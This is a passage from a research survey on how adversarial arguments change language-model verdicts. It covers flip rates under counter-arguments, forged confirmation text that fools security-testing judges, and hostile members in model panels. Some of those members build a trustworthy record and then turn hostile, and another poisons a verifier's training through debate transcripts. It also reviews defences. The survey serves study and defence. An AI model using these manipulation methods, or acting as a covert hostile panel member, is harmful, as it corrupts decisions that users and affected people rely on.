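Allowing strict rules gives the models more options but tightens the size limit. If the recorded minimum falls from three changes to two, the limit falls from six to four, and a working answer with five changes no longer passes. The tighter limit may explain part of the drop among the stronger models, although some smaller models did much better with strict rules. When Qwen3.8-27B reasoned for longer, it got much worse at the version with strict rules, even though its overall score rose.

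Another task requires the model only to get an accepted claim rejected, which is closer to what an adversary usually wants. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 98.3 per cent of these problems at medium effort, and its economy score implies that its solutions almost always used no more changes than the recorded minimum. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 54.2 per cent at high effort, and GPT-OSS-120B solved 13.3 per cent. Deveci and colleagues didn't test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary GPT models, so the best current models may do better.

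Overturning one claim can be easier than working out the status of several. At medium effort, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave every requested status correctly in 63.3 per cent of problems. When it failed, it usually got only a few claims wrong. A defender who uses a model to check the whole file needs those claims to be right, although an adversary may be able to ignore them.

Training can widen this gap. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, by rewarding it when the engine accepted its answers. On new problems, its success rate rose from 24.4 to 80.0 per cent on the six tasks that require changing a theory, but only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent on the six that require analysing or formalising one. An adversary with a copy of a system's reasoning engine could train a model in the same way, then use the engine to test each manipulation before submitting it.

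## Experiments that answer a language model with counter-arguments

Researchers can show a language model an argument against its answer and check whether the answer changes, even when there is no argument graph to edit. In the refund case, a judge model might grant the refund, read two paragraphs claiming that the receipt is forged, and then decide again.

### Answer, counter-argument, second answer

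Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, ran a controlled version of this test on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects:

1. The researchers instruct a model to write an argument for a wrong option.
2. In a new session, the same model or a different one answers the question. The test continues only if this answer is correct.
3. The model reads the argument and answers again.

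In this test, the flip rate counts only answers that were correct at first:

flip rate = (correct first answers that become wrong) / (correct first answers followed by a counter-argument)

In many earlier tests a user expressed doubt, so a model might have changed its answer just to be agreeable. Here the message contained only the argument and a note that it supported another option. The arguments were one, three, five or ten sentences long, and the researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes. In the last column of the table, the message also said that the model had written the argument in an earlier session.

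| Model | Flip rate, all lengths | One sentence | Ten sentences | All lengths, "you wrote this" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 76.6% | 79.3% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 61.4% | 71.9% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 36.3% | 45.8% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 25.1% | 21.3% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 23.4% | 20.7% | 24.0% |
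| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 19.1% | 15.7% | 20.3% |
| Average | 48.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 55.7% |

Each question has four options, so a model that picked its second answer at random would have a flip rate of 75 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate is far above that, which suggests that it followed almost every argument it read.

Lengthening the counter-arguments from one sentence to ten raised the average flip rate by less than 2 points. The two smallest Qwen models flipped about 10 points more often with the longer arguments. The three most resistant models flipped slightly less often, though these differences could be due to chance.

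Telling a model that it had written the argument itself raised the flip rate of every model, by 7.1 points on average. The statement was true, but it omitted that the researchers had asked the model to write the argument. Someone who can edit a system's record of earlier sessions could attach the same statement to any argument.

Each model also read ten-sentence arguments written by the other six. The challenged model's identity explained 76.7 per cent of the variation in flip rates, the writer's identity 12.0 per cent and the subject 9.3 per cent. These shares depend on which models the researchers picked, and the writer's share would have been larger if the seven models had been similarly resistant. The models that were hardest to persuade also tended to write the most persuasive wrong arguments. A model's willingness to write such arguments did not reliably predict its resistance. Llama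 3.1 8B refused 41.3 per cent of the requests, the most of any model, and GPT-5.1 refused 0.1 per cent.

### What makes a counter-argument persuasive

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to persuade each other of wrong answers. The models were o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 32B, Hunyuan 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. In some versions, the challenged model saw the reasoning the persuader produced before writing its message. The researchers then replaced this reasoning with other text.

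| Text added to the persuasive message | Answers that changed to the persuader's option |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| A different model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Real reasoning added 19.5 points and meaningless padding added 16, so most of the gain had little to do with the content of the reasoning. Content still mattered somewhat, since a message with mismatched reasoning was less persuasive than one with no reasoning.

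This seems to conflict with the small effect of length in *Who Flips?*, but Nikeghbal and colleagues lengthened the argument itself, up to ten sentences, and this did affect two of their seven models. Zhao and colleagues always made the correct answer option A and the persuader's answer option D. Swapping the two changed the percentages but not the pattern across models.

The challenged model changed a correct answer less often when it reasoned before answering. The average drop was 3.4 points if the persuader kept its reasoning private and 10.4 points if it didn't. The flip rates in *Who Flips?* might therefore be lower with reasoning turned on.

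Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, tested ten kinds of fallacy on questions with verifiable answers. One example argues that silicon must be the most abundant element in Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The correct answer is oxygen. They first dropped every question that a model got wrong or where it accepted the false claim without being given an argument. They then gave the model up to three rounds of fallacious argument.

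Averaged over all fallacies, Llama 3.1 8B withstood three rounds on about 60 per cent of questions, the 70B version on 70 per cent and the 405B version on 77 per cent. The figures were 66 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 84 per cent for GPT-4 and 89 per cent for DeepSeek-V3. All of these models are now old.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 405B withstood only 29 per cent of arguments that use a word in two senses and 57 per cent of those that misstate the opposing view, but 89 per cent of red herrings, which only distract. Their conclusion that models are weakest against fallacies that distract or distort is therefore broader than these results support. The arguments also contained invented facts, so a model that gave in may have believed the facts instead of missing the fallacy. A control with the same invented facts and no fallacy would have separated these two explanations.

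The newest models in these experiments faced only one line of pushback at a time. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 240 short moral cases. They replayed each conversation with and without the pushback and counted only the difference. This control matters because models change some answers even when nobody objects. On long calculations, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26 per cent of its answers this way.

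The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pushback added for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten of the models, the ranking under stated opinions had almost no correlation with the ranking under bare challenges. Opus 5 barely moved under either. A designer who tested only stated opinions would prefer Sonnet 4.6 to GPT-5 mini, but testing only mild challenges would reverse that preference.

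### How close these tests come to a smallest change

The distance to change depends on the most effective argument, whereas a flip rate averages over all of them. Nikeghbal and colleagues came closer to measuring that distance with MaxFlip, a collection of the arguments that flipped the most models on each question. The average flip rate was 61.5 per cent with MaxFlip, compared with 50.2 per cent with each model's own ten-sentence arguments. Qwen3.5 9B's rate rose from 45.8 to 69.4 per cent, while GPT-5.1's hardly changed. Because the researchers chose the arguments by their effect on these same seven models, a new model might respond less.

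Even this can only set an upper limit on the distance, while an exact solver on an argument graph also gives a lower limit. The upper limit comes from an argument that changes the model's answer. If none of the arguments tried changes the answer, there is still no lower limit, because an untried argument might have changed it.

The number of rounds it takes to change a model's answer is the closest equivalent to counting edits. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) sent up to four persuasive messages and checked the model's yes-or-no answer after each. They used 1,236 questions on general facts, medicine and hate speech, and tested six models: GPT-4o mini, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, and the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5. For Llama 3.2 3B, 82.5 per cent of changes came after the first message. Its average turn of change was between 1.1 and 1.4,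 depending on the subject, while GPT-4o mini's was between 3.2 and 5.3.

The average of 5.3 exceeds the four messages sent because the scale assigns 5 to answers that changed only in a final check and 6 to answers that never changed. This average is hard to interpret because if half the answers change after the first message and half never change, it is 3.5, as if every answer had lasted three or four rounds. Shen and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the share of answers that survive one, two and three rounds.

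Some answers are also easier to change than others. Huang and Zhang asked each model the same moral question 21 times and compared questions where its answers split with those where they all agreed. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved answers about 40 points more on the split questions. Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on its ten most divided questions, against 25.5 on average. The split roughly indicates how close an answer is to changing, as the gap between a target's strength and the threshold does in a scored argument graph. A defender can estimate the split without writing any counter-arguments, although even unanimous answers sometimes changed.

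*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) comes closest to measuring a distance. It studies programs that read a text, partly under an adversary's control, and decide whether it confirms a finding. For each program, Fujiyama and Shamim measured how much of the text the adversary must control before a false finding passes. A fixed rule that looks for certain words failed once the adversary controlled 2 per cent of the text. For eight language-model judges, the median was 50 per cent. In a text of typical length, that is about 6 characters for the rule and 157 for the median of the judges.

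A separate search looked for the shortest forged text that would change a judge's conclusion. Across four judge models, the median length ranged from 20 to 79 characters, and the search succeeded in 8 or 9 of 12 cases for each model. Three characters were enough to fool the most vulnerable fixed rules. The language models were harder to fool than these rules, but a sentence was often enough. These lengths are upper limits, because a better search could find shorter text.

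The most effective defence was to base the decision on evidence that the adversary can't write, which cut successful forgeries from 97 per cent to zero. For the refund, this would mean checking the shop's own payment records instead of a document that either party supplies. The defence fails if the adversary also controls those records.

### Making models harder to persuade

Huang and colleagues tried two fixes. In one, they instructed the models to keep correct answers when faced with persuasive arguments. In the other, they trained the models further on 400 examples per model in which persuasion had succeeded, paired with replies that identify the tactic and keep the original answer. The table shows the share of answers that withstood persuasion.

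| Model | No fix | Instruction | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The instruction helped every model at least a little, but training barely helped the two Llama models. Asking a model to state its confidence along with its answer lowered its resistance in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject.

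Researchers have also prompted models to examine the argument. Zhao and colleagues told models to look for weak logic and unsupported claims, and this made several of them harder to persuade. Shen and colleagues told GPT-4 to reason step by step, which raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

All the persuasive messages in Huang and colleagues' experiment argued for false answers, so a model that ignored them all would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-4o mini, which scored 98.6 per cent, may have learned either to recognise bad arguments or to ignore arguments altogether. Huang and colleagues checked that the trained models could still answer the questions correctly, but not whether they would change a wrong answer when given a sound correction. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt can suppress useful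 changes to a model's answers.

### Telling robustness from stubbornness

The main objection to flip rates is that a model is often right to change its answer. If a shop disputing a refund produces a till log with no record of the sale, a judge model that still grants the refund isn't robust in any useful sense.

*Who Flips?* partly answers this by challenging only correct first answers, and only with arguments for wrong options, so every flip is an error. But an error can still be reasonable. A model that is 55 per cent sure of a historical date has some reason to switch if it reads a detailed case for another date and can't check it. This may be part of why flip rates ran from 20.9 per cent in elementary mathematics, where a model can redo the sum, to 80.8 per cent in moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues didn't test whether a sound argument can correct a wrong answer.

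Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how often models give in to unsupported suggestions and how often they accept evidence. When a model's first answer was correct, a user suggested a wrong one without giving a reason. When its first answer was wrong, the model received a reference text supporting the correct one. A good model should rarely change its answer in the first case and usually change it in the second. Ma and colleagues report the two rates separately, but subtracting the first from the second gives a simple score that reflects both.

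| Model | Correct answers abandoned without a reason | Wrong answers corrected after evidence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | −9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | +9.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | +36.6 |

A model that never changes its answer scores 0, and so does one that changes equally often whatever it reads. The two Llama models scored below 0. All four models also corrected fewer answers when the same reference text was presented as the user's own opinion, which is a small sign that they respond to the source as well as the content.

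Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist unsupported pushback. On a fact-checking dataset, this lowered Llama 3.1 8B's rate of unjustified changes by 32.9 points, but it also lowered the rate of justified corrections by around 50 points. The two Llama models and Gemma each showed this trade-off on three of the four datasets. In Qwen3 8B, which had yielded least before training, the training made unjustified changes more common on all four.

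The same training avoided the trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B on questions about little-known people and things, where it improved both behaviours. Training on both goals at once also helped, but it didn't improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both behaviours, which would explain why suppressing one tends to damage the other. The four models are small, and larger ones may separate the two behaviours more cleanly.

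This score doesn't show whether a model can tell a sound argument from a fluent bad one, because the unjustified changes followed bare assertions. Testing this would take pairs of arguments on the same question, matched for length and style, with one for the right answer and one for a wrong one. None of these experiments used such pairs.

Huang and Zhang tested models on arithmetic questions, where every change of answer is either a correction or a mistake. When presented with an opposing opinion, Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51.1 points, while Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. A flip rate would count all of these changes as failures. The difference between the models may be due to recalculation. Fresh calculations appeared in 15 per cent of Sonnet 4.6's replies when there was no pushback, but in 70 to 91 per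 cent under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work.

Showing a model its working can also make it less likely to change its answer. When the researchers inserted a full derivation into Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer, the model kept a correct result more often than when it saw only the result. Under bare challenges, a derivation with one corrupted step had much the same effect on a wrong result. The benefit for correct answers was no longer clear on new problems, so the effect may hold only in narrow conditions.

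### Questions without an agreed answer

Many disputes have no agreed correct answer. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion, each with three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. The models tested were Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B, gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

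The effect depended heavily on the format. Mistral 7B moved to the arguments' side on 63 per cent of the questions when it had to say whether it agreed with a stated view and the arguments came as one block of text. Models almost always stayed neutral when they had to confirm a stated view with a yes or no.

Using more arguments wasn't consistently more persuasive. But each question had its own fixed list of arguments, so questions with different numbers of arguments also differed in topic. The experiment therefore can't show how many arguments it would have taken to change a given answer.

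Replacing the arguments with ones about a different question usually weakened the effect, and Cisneros-Velarde infers that the arguments' content matters more than sycophancy. That seems right for most of the models, but for Gemma 3 4B, arguments about another question of the same type worked just as well in some formats.

Whether any of these changes was a mistake is a matter of opinion. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, therefore score how well a model defends its answer instead of whether it keeps it. They gave nine models 200 moral dilemmas and proceeded in four steps:

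1. The model gives a verdict and its reasons.
2. A judge model identifies the pattern of reasoning, such as an argument from consequences, and adapts a standard list of critical questions for that pattern. For an argument from consequences, one might ask how likely the predicted outcome is.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether the claims are believable, whether they bear on the conclusion, and whether they give enough reason to accept it.

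The judges agreed 89.6 per cent of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one criterion, and people settled the other cases. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0 per cent of cases, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 3.3 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4.3 per cent. GLM 5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Mistral Large each failed in 7 to 13 per cent. Llama 3.3 failed in 50.6 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 54.8 per cent.

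Henselmans and colleagues recorded separately whether the model stuck to its position, because withdrawing a claim can be a legitimate response to a good question. Models contradicted or abandoned their position outright in only 2.1 per cent of the scored defences. More often they hedged, adding conditions to a verdict they had first stated without any. Low-scoring defences contained more words like "might" and "could" but were about as long as high-scoring ones.

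This makes Sonnet 4.6's result hard to interpret. The model helped judge the defences, including its own, but GPT-5.4 failed them at about the same rate, so bias is an unlikely explanation. Sonnet 4.6 may be evasive under questioning, or it may be the most willing to admit that a hard dilemma is hard, which would fit its habit of rechecking sums in Huang and Zhang's experiment. The scoring can't distinguish these explanations because it records that a claim has narrowed, but not whether it should have.

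Henselmans and colleagues suggest giving the model a role and letting the people affected accept or reject its concessions. In the refund case, a judge model might change its verdict from "grant the refund" to "grant it if the till log shows the sale". This change could count against the model under the current scoring, even though the customer and the shop might both think the new verdict is better.

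## Experiments with hostile members in panels of language models

When several models decide together whether to grant a refund, an adversary may find it easier to take over one of them than to persuade them all from outside. The distance to a different decision is then the number of models the adversary must corrupt. Suppose three models vote unanimously to grant the refund. If they never see each other's answers, the adversary must corrupt two of them, so the distance is 2. If the vote was two to one, the distance is 1. But if the models discuss the case first, a corrupted model may persuade an honest one, so the distance can be smaller than the vote count indicates.

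### One hostile member among several

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, tested panels of three copies of the same model, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and three small open models. One copy received a wrong answer and instructions to argue for it. After three rounds of discussion, the panel chose its answer by majority vote. The hostile member usually lowered accuracy by 10 to almost 40 per cent, and GPT-4o was the most resistant.

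Extending the discussion to as many as nine rounds didn't help, because members that had adopted the wrong answer didn't switch back. Larger panels were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy with every round. Warning the honest members about a possible adversary helped some models but not others.

Counting corrupted members can also understate an adversary's influence. Cui and Du (2025), in *MAD-Spear*, planted hostile text in outside material that one member of a four-member panel used. That member then formatted its message to look like several members confidently backing the same wrong answer. On one set of arithmetic problems, the panel's accuracy fell from 100 to 26.67 per cent. The manipulation worked just as well when the adversary controlled only one member of six. The accuracies in the main tests are all multiples of one fifteenth, so the problem sets may have been very small.

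A system could count only one vote per registered member, but the invented voices would still influence the honest members. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that the member receiving a message should calculate how much confidence the message deserves, so that a hostile sender can't set its own rating.

### Learning which members to believe

Stan and Napoletano tested a defence that uses only each member's record. Their panel consisted of Gemma 3 27B, Phi-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. Each member proposed an answer and then made two more moves, each of which was a proposal, a challenge or a concession. The main test used 1,500 true-or-false claims, with three runs of each.

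The hostile members were language models that had the correct answer and instructions to argue against it while behaving like ordinary members. About nine in ten of their proposals were wrong, as intended. The table shows the share of claims that each method judged correctly.

| Method | No hostile members | One of three | Two of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote on first answers | 73.4% | 57.3% | 36.9% |
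| Mixture-of-Agents | 71.8% | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Reliability weighting, simple version | 75.1% | 79.4% | 73.4% |
| Reliability weighting, full version | 75.8% | 81.2% | 89.2% |
| Logistic regression on the same moves | 75.1% | 81.4% | 86.5% |
| ArgLLMs | 78.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |

In Mixture-of-Agents, another model reads the members' responses and writes the final answer. Reliability weighting does not use the text of the responses. Its simple version uses claims with known answers to estimate how often each member is right. The full version also learns what kinds of mistakes each member makes, such as calling true claims false more often than the reverse.

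If a member is right with probability p, its vote has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is positive if p is above one half, zero at one half and negative below it. A consistently wrong member's vote therefore counts as evidence for the opposite answer.

Suppose two hostile members have been right in 20 per cent of past refund cases and an honest one in 65 per cent. Both hostile members now say "refuse", and the honest one says "grant". A hostile member's "refuse" is four times as likely if the customer deserves the refund as if they don't, because 0.8/0.2 = 4. The honest member's vote favours the refund by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86 to 1. If the odds were even before the vote and the votes are independent, they are now

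4 × 4 × 1.86 ≈ 30 to 1

in favour of the refund, a probability of about 97 per cent. A majority vote would have refused it.

The actual method is more cautious because it pulls each estimate towards the middle. In one test case, the correct answer was "true" and both hostile members argued for "false". The honest member switched to "false" and then back. Majority voting gave the wrong answer, but the simple version of the weighting gave "true" with 89 per cent confidence. Two thirds of the evidence for "true" came from the members it rated as untrustworthy.

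This also explains why the full version did better with two hostile members than with none. The honest models were right about 70 per cent of the time and the hostile ones were wrong about 90 per cent of the time, so a hostile member's vote, once reversed, was more reliable than an honest member's vote.

That advantage depends on an adversary who knows the truth and opposes it every time. A manipulator who only wants the shop to keep its money would say "refuse" whether or not the customer deserved a refund. Such a vote contains no information to reverse, so the method could at best ignore it. With two such members, the panel would be about as accurate as its one honest member, far below 89.2 per cent.

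Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did nearly as well using the same record of moves. With two hostile members, it scored 75.3 per cent on biomedical questions, compared with 84.0 for the full version, and 74.3 per cent on general exam questions, compared with 72.1. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from learning which members are reliable, not from the full version's formula.

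### Why ArgLLMs' score didn't change

ArgLLMs was the most accurate method in the table when the panel had no hostile members. Its score stayed the same with one or two hostile members because it writes and scores its own arguments and never uses the panel's answers.

For a fairer test, Stan and Napoletano put the same adversary inside ArgLLMs, in place of the model that writes the arguments. It made a strong case for the wrong verdict and a weak case for the right one, while the model that scores the arguments remained honest. Accuracy fell by 24 to 28 points, to only slightly above chance on true-or-false claims. Honest scoring therefore gave only partial protection against an adversary that wrote the arguments.

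This comparison still favours the panel, because the adversary wrote all of ArgLLMs' arguments but controlled only two of the panel's three members. Mixture-of-Agents is a more even comparison because it had the same two hostile members as reliability weighting. Its accuracy fell by 23.5 points, compared with 1.7 for the simple weighting.

### How errors spread in a discussion

The hostile members also changed honest members' answers. With one hostile member on the panel, honest members switched to its answer in 10.9 per cent of cases on the true-or-false claims, 18.6 per cent on biomedical questions and 2.9 per cent on general exam questions. On one psychology question, the honest member first answered correctly, but switched to the hostile members' answer after both challenged it, and did not switch back. Mixture-of-Agents then gave the wrong answer, but reliability weighting gave the correct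 one.

Stan and Napoletano repeated the analysis using only the first answers, which members give before they see anyone else's. This improved accuracy under manipulation in 11 of 12 comparisons. With two hostile members on the true-or-false claims, the simple version's accuracy rose from 73.6 to 93.3 per cent and the full version's from 89.2 to 93.6 per cent.

When all the members were honest, discussion did little to improve true-or-false verdicts. It changed 353 of 4,500, correcting 185 and spoiling 168, for a net gain of 17. When two members were hostile, the simple version lost almost 900 correct verdicts by including discussion. Discussion helped honest panels more on questions with more possible answers.

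A discussion can be much more useful if one member knows things the others don't. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested panels of three models over five rounds. Two members were always Llama 3.1 70B, and the third was another Llama, an honest GPT-OSS-120B or a hostile GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows how the honest Llama models did on hard maths problems. A revision counts as harmful if the new answer is wrong, even if the old one was wrong too.

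| Third member | Answers revised after the first round | Share of revisions that were harmful | Harmful revisions as a share of all answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another Llama | 12.3% | 89.1% | 11.0% | 41.8% |
| Honest GPT-OSS-120B | 42.2% | 35.2% | 14.8% | 71.1% |
| Hostile GPT-OSS-120B | 44.2% | 90.0% | 39.8% | 21.8% |

The Llama models revised their answers far more often with the hostile newcomer than with another Llama, so harmful revisions more than tripled and final accuracy roughly halved. The share of revisions that were harmful was hardly higher.

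This matters for deciding whether to let an unknown model join. If the newcomer is hostile with probability q, admitting it helps on average as long as

q < gain / (gain + loss)

where the gain is the benefit from an honest newcomer and the loss is the harm from a hostile one. Nilayam and colleagues measured both by the share of revisions that were harmful. The last column uses final accuracy instead.

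| Original members | Highest acceptable q, by harmful share of revisions | Highest acceptable q, by final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard maths | 98% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1, hard maths | 88% | 96% |
| Llama 1B, easier maths | 77% | 34% |

Final accuracy is closer to what users care about, and by that measure, anyone building a panel from the weakest models should be much more careful about which other models to include.

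Nilayam and colleagues also tested whether replacing one honest member with a different model would protect a panel from a hostile one. For problems that every honest member had answered correctly at first, they measured how often at least one honest member ended up wrong, which is a panel version of the flip rate for single models. The rate was 13.6 per cent for three honest Llama models and 30.8 per cent when one of the three was hostile. Replacing one of the two honest Llamas with an honest GPT-OSS-120B lowered it to 6.1 per cent, even though the hostile Llama remained. With GPT-4.1 in place of Llama, the three rates were 8.7, 9.1 and 5.4 per cent.

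They credit the improvement to diversity, but ability may explain much of it. In the panels without a hostile member, the Llama models' accuracy rose from 44 to 70 per cent after they saw GPT-OSS-120B's answers once, so GPT-OSS-120B was probably much better at these problems. The 6.1 per cent also includes GPT-OSS-120B's own answers. Adding a different model of equal ability would have been a cleaner test of diversity.

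The quality of the hostile member's argument made little difference on a panel of GPT-4.1 models. As the messages ranged from a bare wrong answer to an elaborate false derivation, the panel flip rate was 7.5, 5.4, 5.8 and 10.0 per cent, with no clear trend. Amayuelas and colleagues had found that choosing the most persuasive of several drafts lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o panels by about 7 more points on questions about common misconceptions. The results may differ because a model can recheck a calculation, however well someone argues for the wrong result, but has no equally reliable way to check a popular myth.

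### Members that turn hostile later

Reliability weighting needs about 25 claims with known answers, and it works only if hostile members misbehave on those claims. Stan and Napoletano also tried a standard method that needs no known answers and estimates reliability from how often members agree. With two hostile members, it scored 17.8 per cent on the true-or-false claims. The hostile pair usually agreed with each other, so the method treated them as the reliable ones.

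Labelled claims don't help if the hostile members answer them honestly. When two members behaved well on all the labelled claims and then turned hostile, the simple version scored 17 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for a majority vote. When they had already been hostile on a fifth of the labelled claims, the simple version scored 45 per cent. Retesting members regularly would therefore limit the damage.

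Weighting votes by past accuracy can reduce the number of members an adversary has to corrupt. Suppose one member of a panel of three has been right 90 per cent of the time and the other two 70 per cent. The best member's vote is worth odds of 9 to 1, and the other two votes together are worth only (0.7/0.3)² ≈ 5.4 to 1, so the best member can outvote them. If that member turns hostile after building up this record, the adversary can control the result with one member, whereas a majority vote would require two.

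Members can also take turns being hostile. In a simulation, Stan and Napoletano corrupted two randomly chosen members on each claim and made 40 per cent of their moves wrong. Majority voting and both versions of the weighting then scored between 55 and 57 per cent. When the corrupted members were always wrong, the full version scored 81 per cent, because every member was wrong more often than right and the method could reverse them all. The simple version fell to 30 per cent, because it judges members partly by comparing them with each other.

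Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniRep*, tried to catch members that build trust before turning hostile. Their system combines each member's record with a check of its current answer, which includes a rating by a small language model. It also limits the combined influence of members that run on the same model. Across seven kinds of manipulation, it averaged 61.95 per cent on maths problems, compared with 54.37 per cent for the best alternative. It beat every alternative in 84 of 112 combinations of panel, corrupted members and manipulation.

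This approach reacts faster than one based only on past records, but it again requires a model to judge the content of an answer, and a persuasive answer might fool it. Stan and Napoletano deliberately avoided this weakness.

### Manipulating a judge through its training

A hostile debater can do harm while defending the right answer. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, studied systems in which a smaller model, the verifier, trains on debate transcripts to become a better judge. The hostile debater argues for the correct answer to the question that people monitor, but chooses its evidence and wording to mislead the verifier about a second, hidden question on the same subject. Unlike an obfuscated argument, this one supports a true answer, so checking the answer does not expose the manipulation.

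In one example, a woman in a story complains to a company about a missing order. The monitored question is what she never received, and the answer is a reply to her complaint. The hostile debater defends this answer but mentions that the mailman brought a letter on Wednesday. After training, when given a reworded question about her parcel, the verifier says it arrived on Wednesday, but the correct answer is Tuesday.

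Wang and colleagues compared verifiers before and after training on 222 pairs of questions about stories. Each pair had a monitored question and a hidden one, which they reworded in 100 ways. They recorded damage if the verifier's confidence in the correct answer fell too far on any rewording, relative to its improvement on the monitored question. They found damage on 103 hidden questions after training GPT-OSS-20B on hostile transcripts and on 90 after training it on honest ones. On 101 pairs of science questions, the counts were 40 and 35. Two other verifiers showed the same pattern.

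The averages alone, however, would have favored the verifier trained on hostile transcripts. Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct answers to the hidden story questions an average probability of 0.52 before training, 0.57 after honest training and 0.65 after hostile training.

The evidence that the hostile arguments caused the extra damage is weaker. Honest training alone damaged 90 of the 222 answers, and the difference of 13 could be due to chance for any one model. There were also fewer hostile transcripts, and they contained a short string of text that a program had optimised against the verifier, so the choice of evidence may not have caused the extra damage.

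The damage score also favours honest training in some cases. It is the loss on the hidden question divided by the gain on the monitored one, so a verifier that learned less gets a worse score for the same loss. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain on the story questions was 0.36 after honest training and 0.30 after hostile training.

The audit can support a conclusion even when its search finds no damage, unlike the searches for persuasive counter-arguments. In that case, the auditor draws n new rewordings at random. If all of them pass, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that at least a share 0.05^(1/n) of all rewordings from the same source would pass, which is about 97 per cent when n is 100. However, up to about 3 per cent could still fail, and an adversary who can choose the wording needs only one of those.

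### What overall accuracy can hide

Although these three experiments manipulate different things, overall accuracy is a poor way to detect manipulation in all of them. In Stan and Napoletano's panel, accuracy rose when hostile members joined and the system learned to reverse their votes. Wang and colleagues found that average accuracy improved while more answers were damaged. Nilayam and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 panels with and without a hostile GPT-4.1 member. The honest members gave 1,173 correct final answers in both, but 78 answers that were correct without the hostile member were wrong with it, and another 78 went from wrong to correct.

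An adversary usually cares about a particular verdict, so a defender should compare the verdicts in individual cases with and without each member. This takes a lot of computation when the panel holds a discussion, because the discussion has to be repeated without each member in turn. If the panel only votes on first answers, the defender can just recount the votes.

All three experiments gave the adversary the correct answers, which a real one might not have. But neither panel experiment tested an adversary that adapted to how the system combined answers. Such an adversary could answer honestly in a thousand refund cases and lie in the one that matters. Regular testing would probably miss this, because a single lie barely affects a member's record. The member would keep its high weight, which might be enough to decide the case.

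## Dutch police software that asks whether more information could change its verdict

Most of the measures so far start from a finished argument graph. The Dutch police don't have one when someone first reports online fraud, because the report often leaves out facts that could change the verdict. Since September 2019 they have used a program that asks for the missing facts and stops when no further answer could change the verdict.

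### Graphs with uncertain parts

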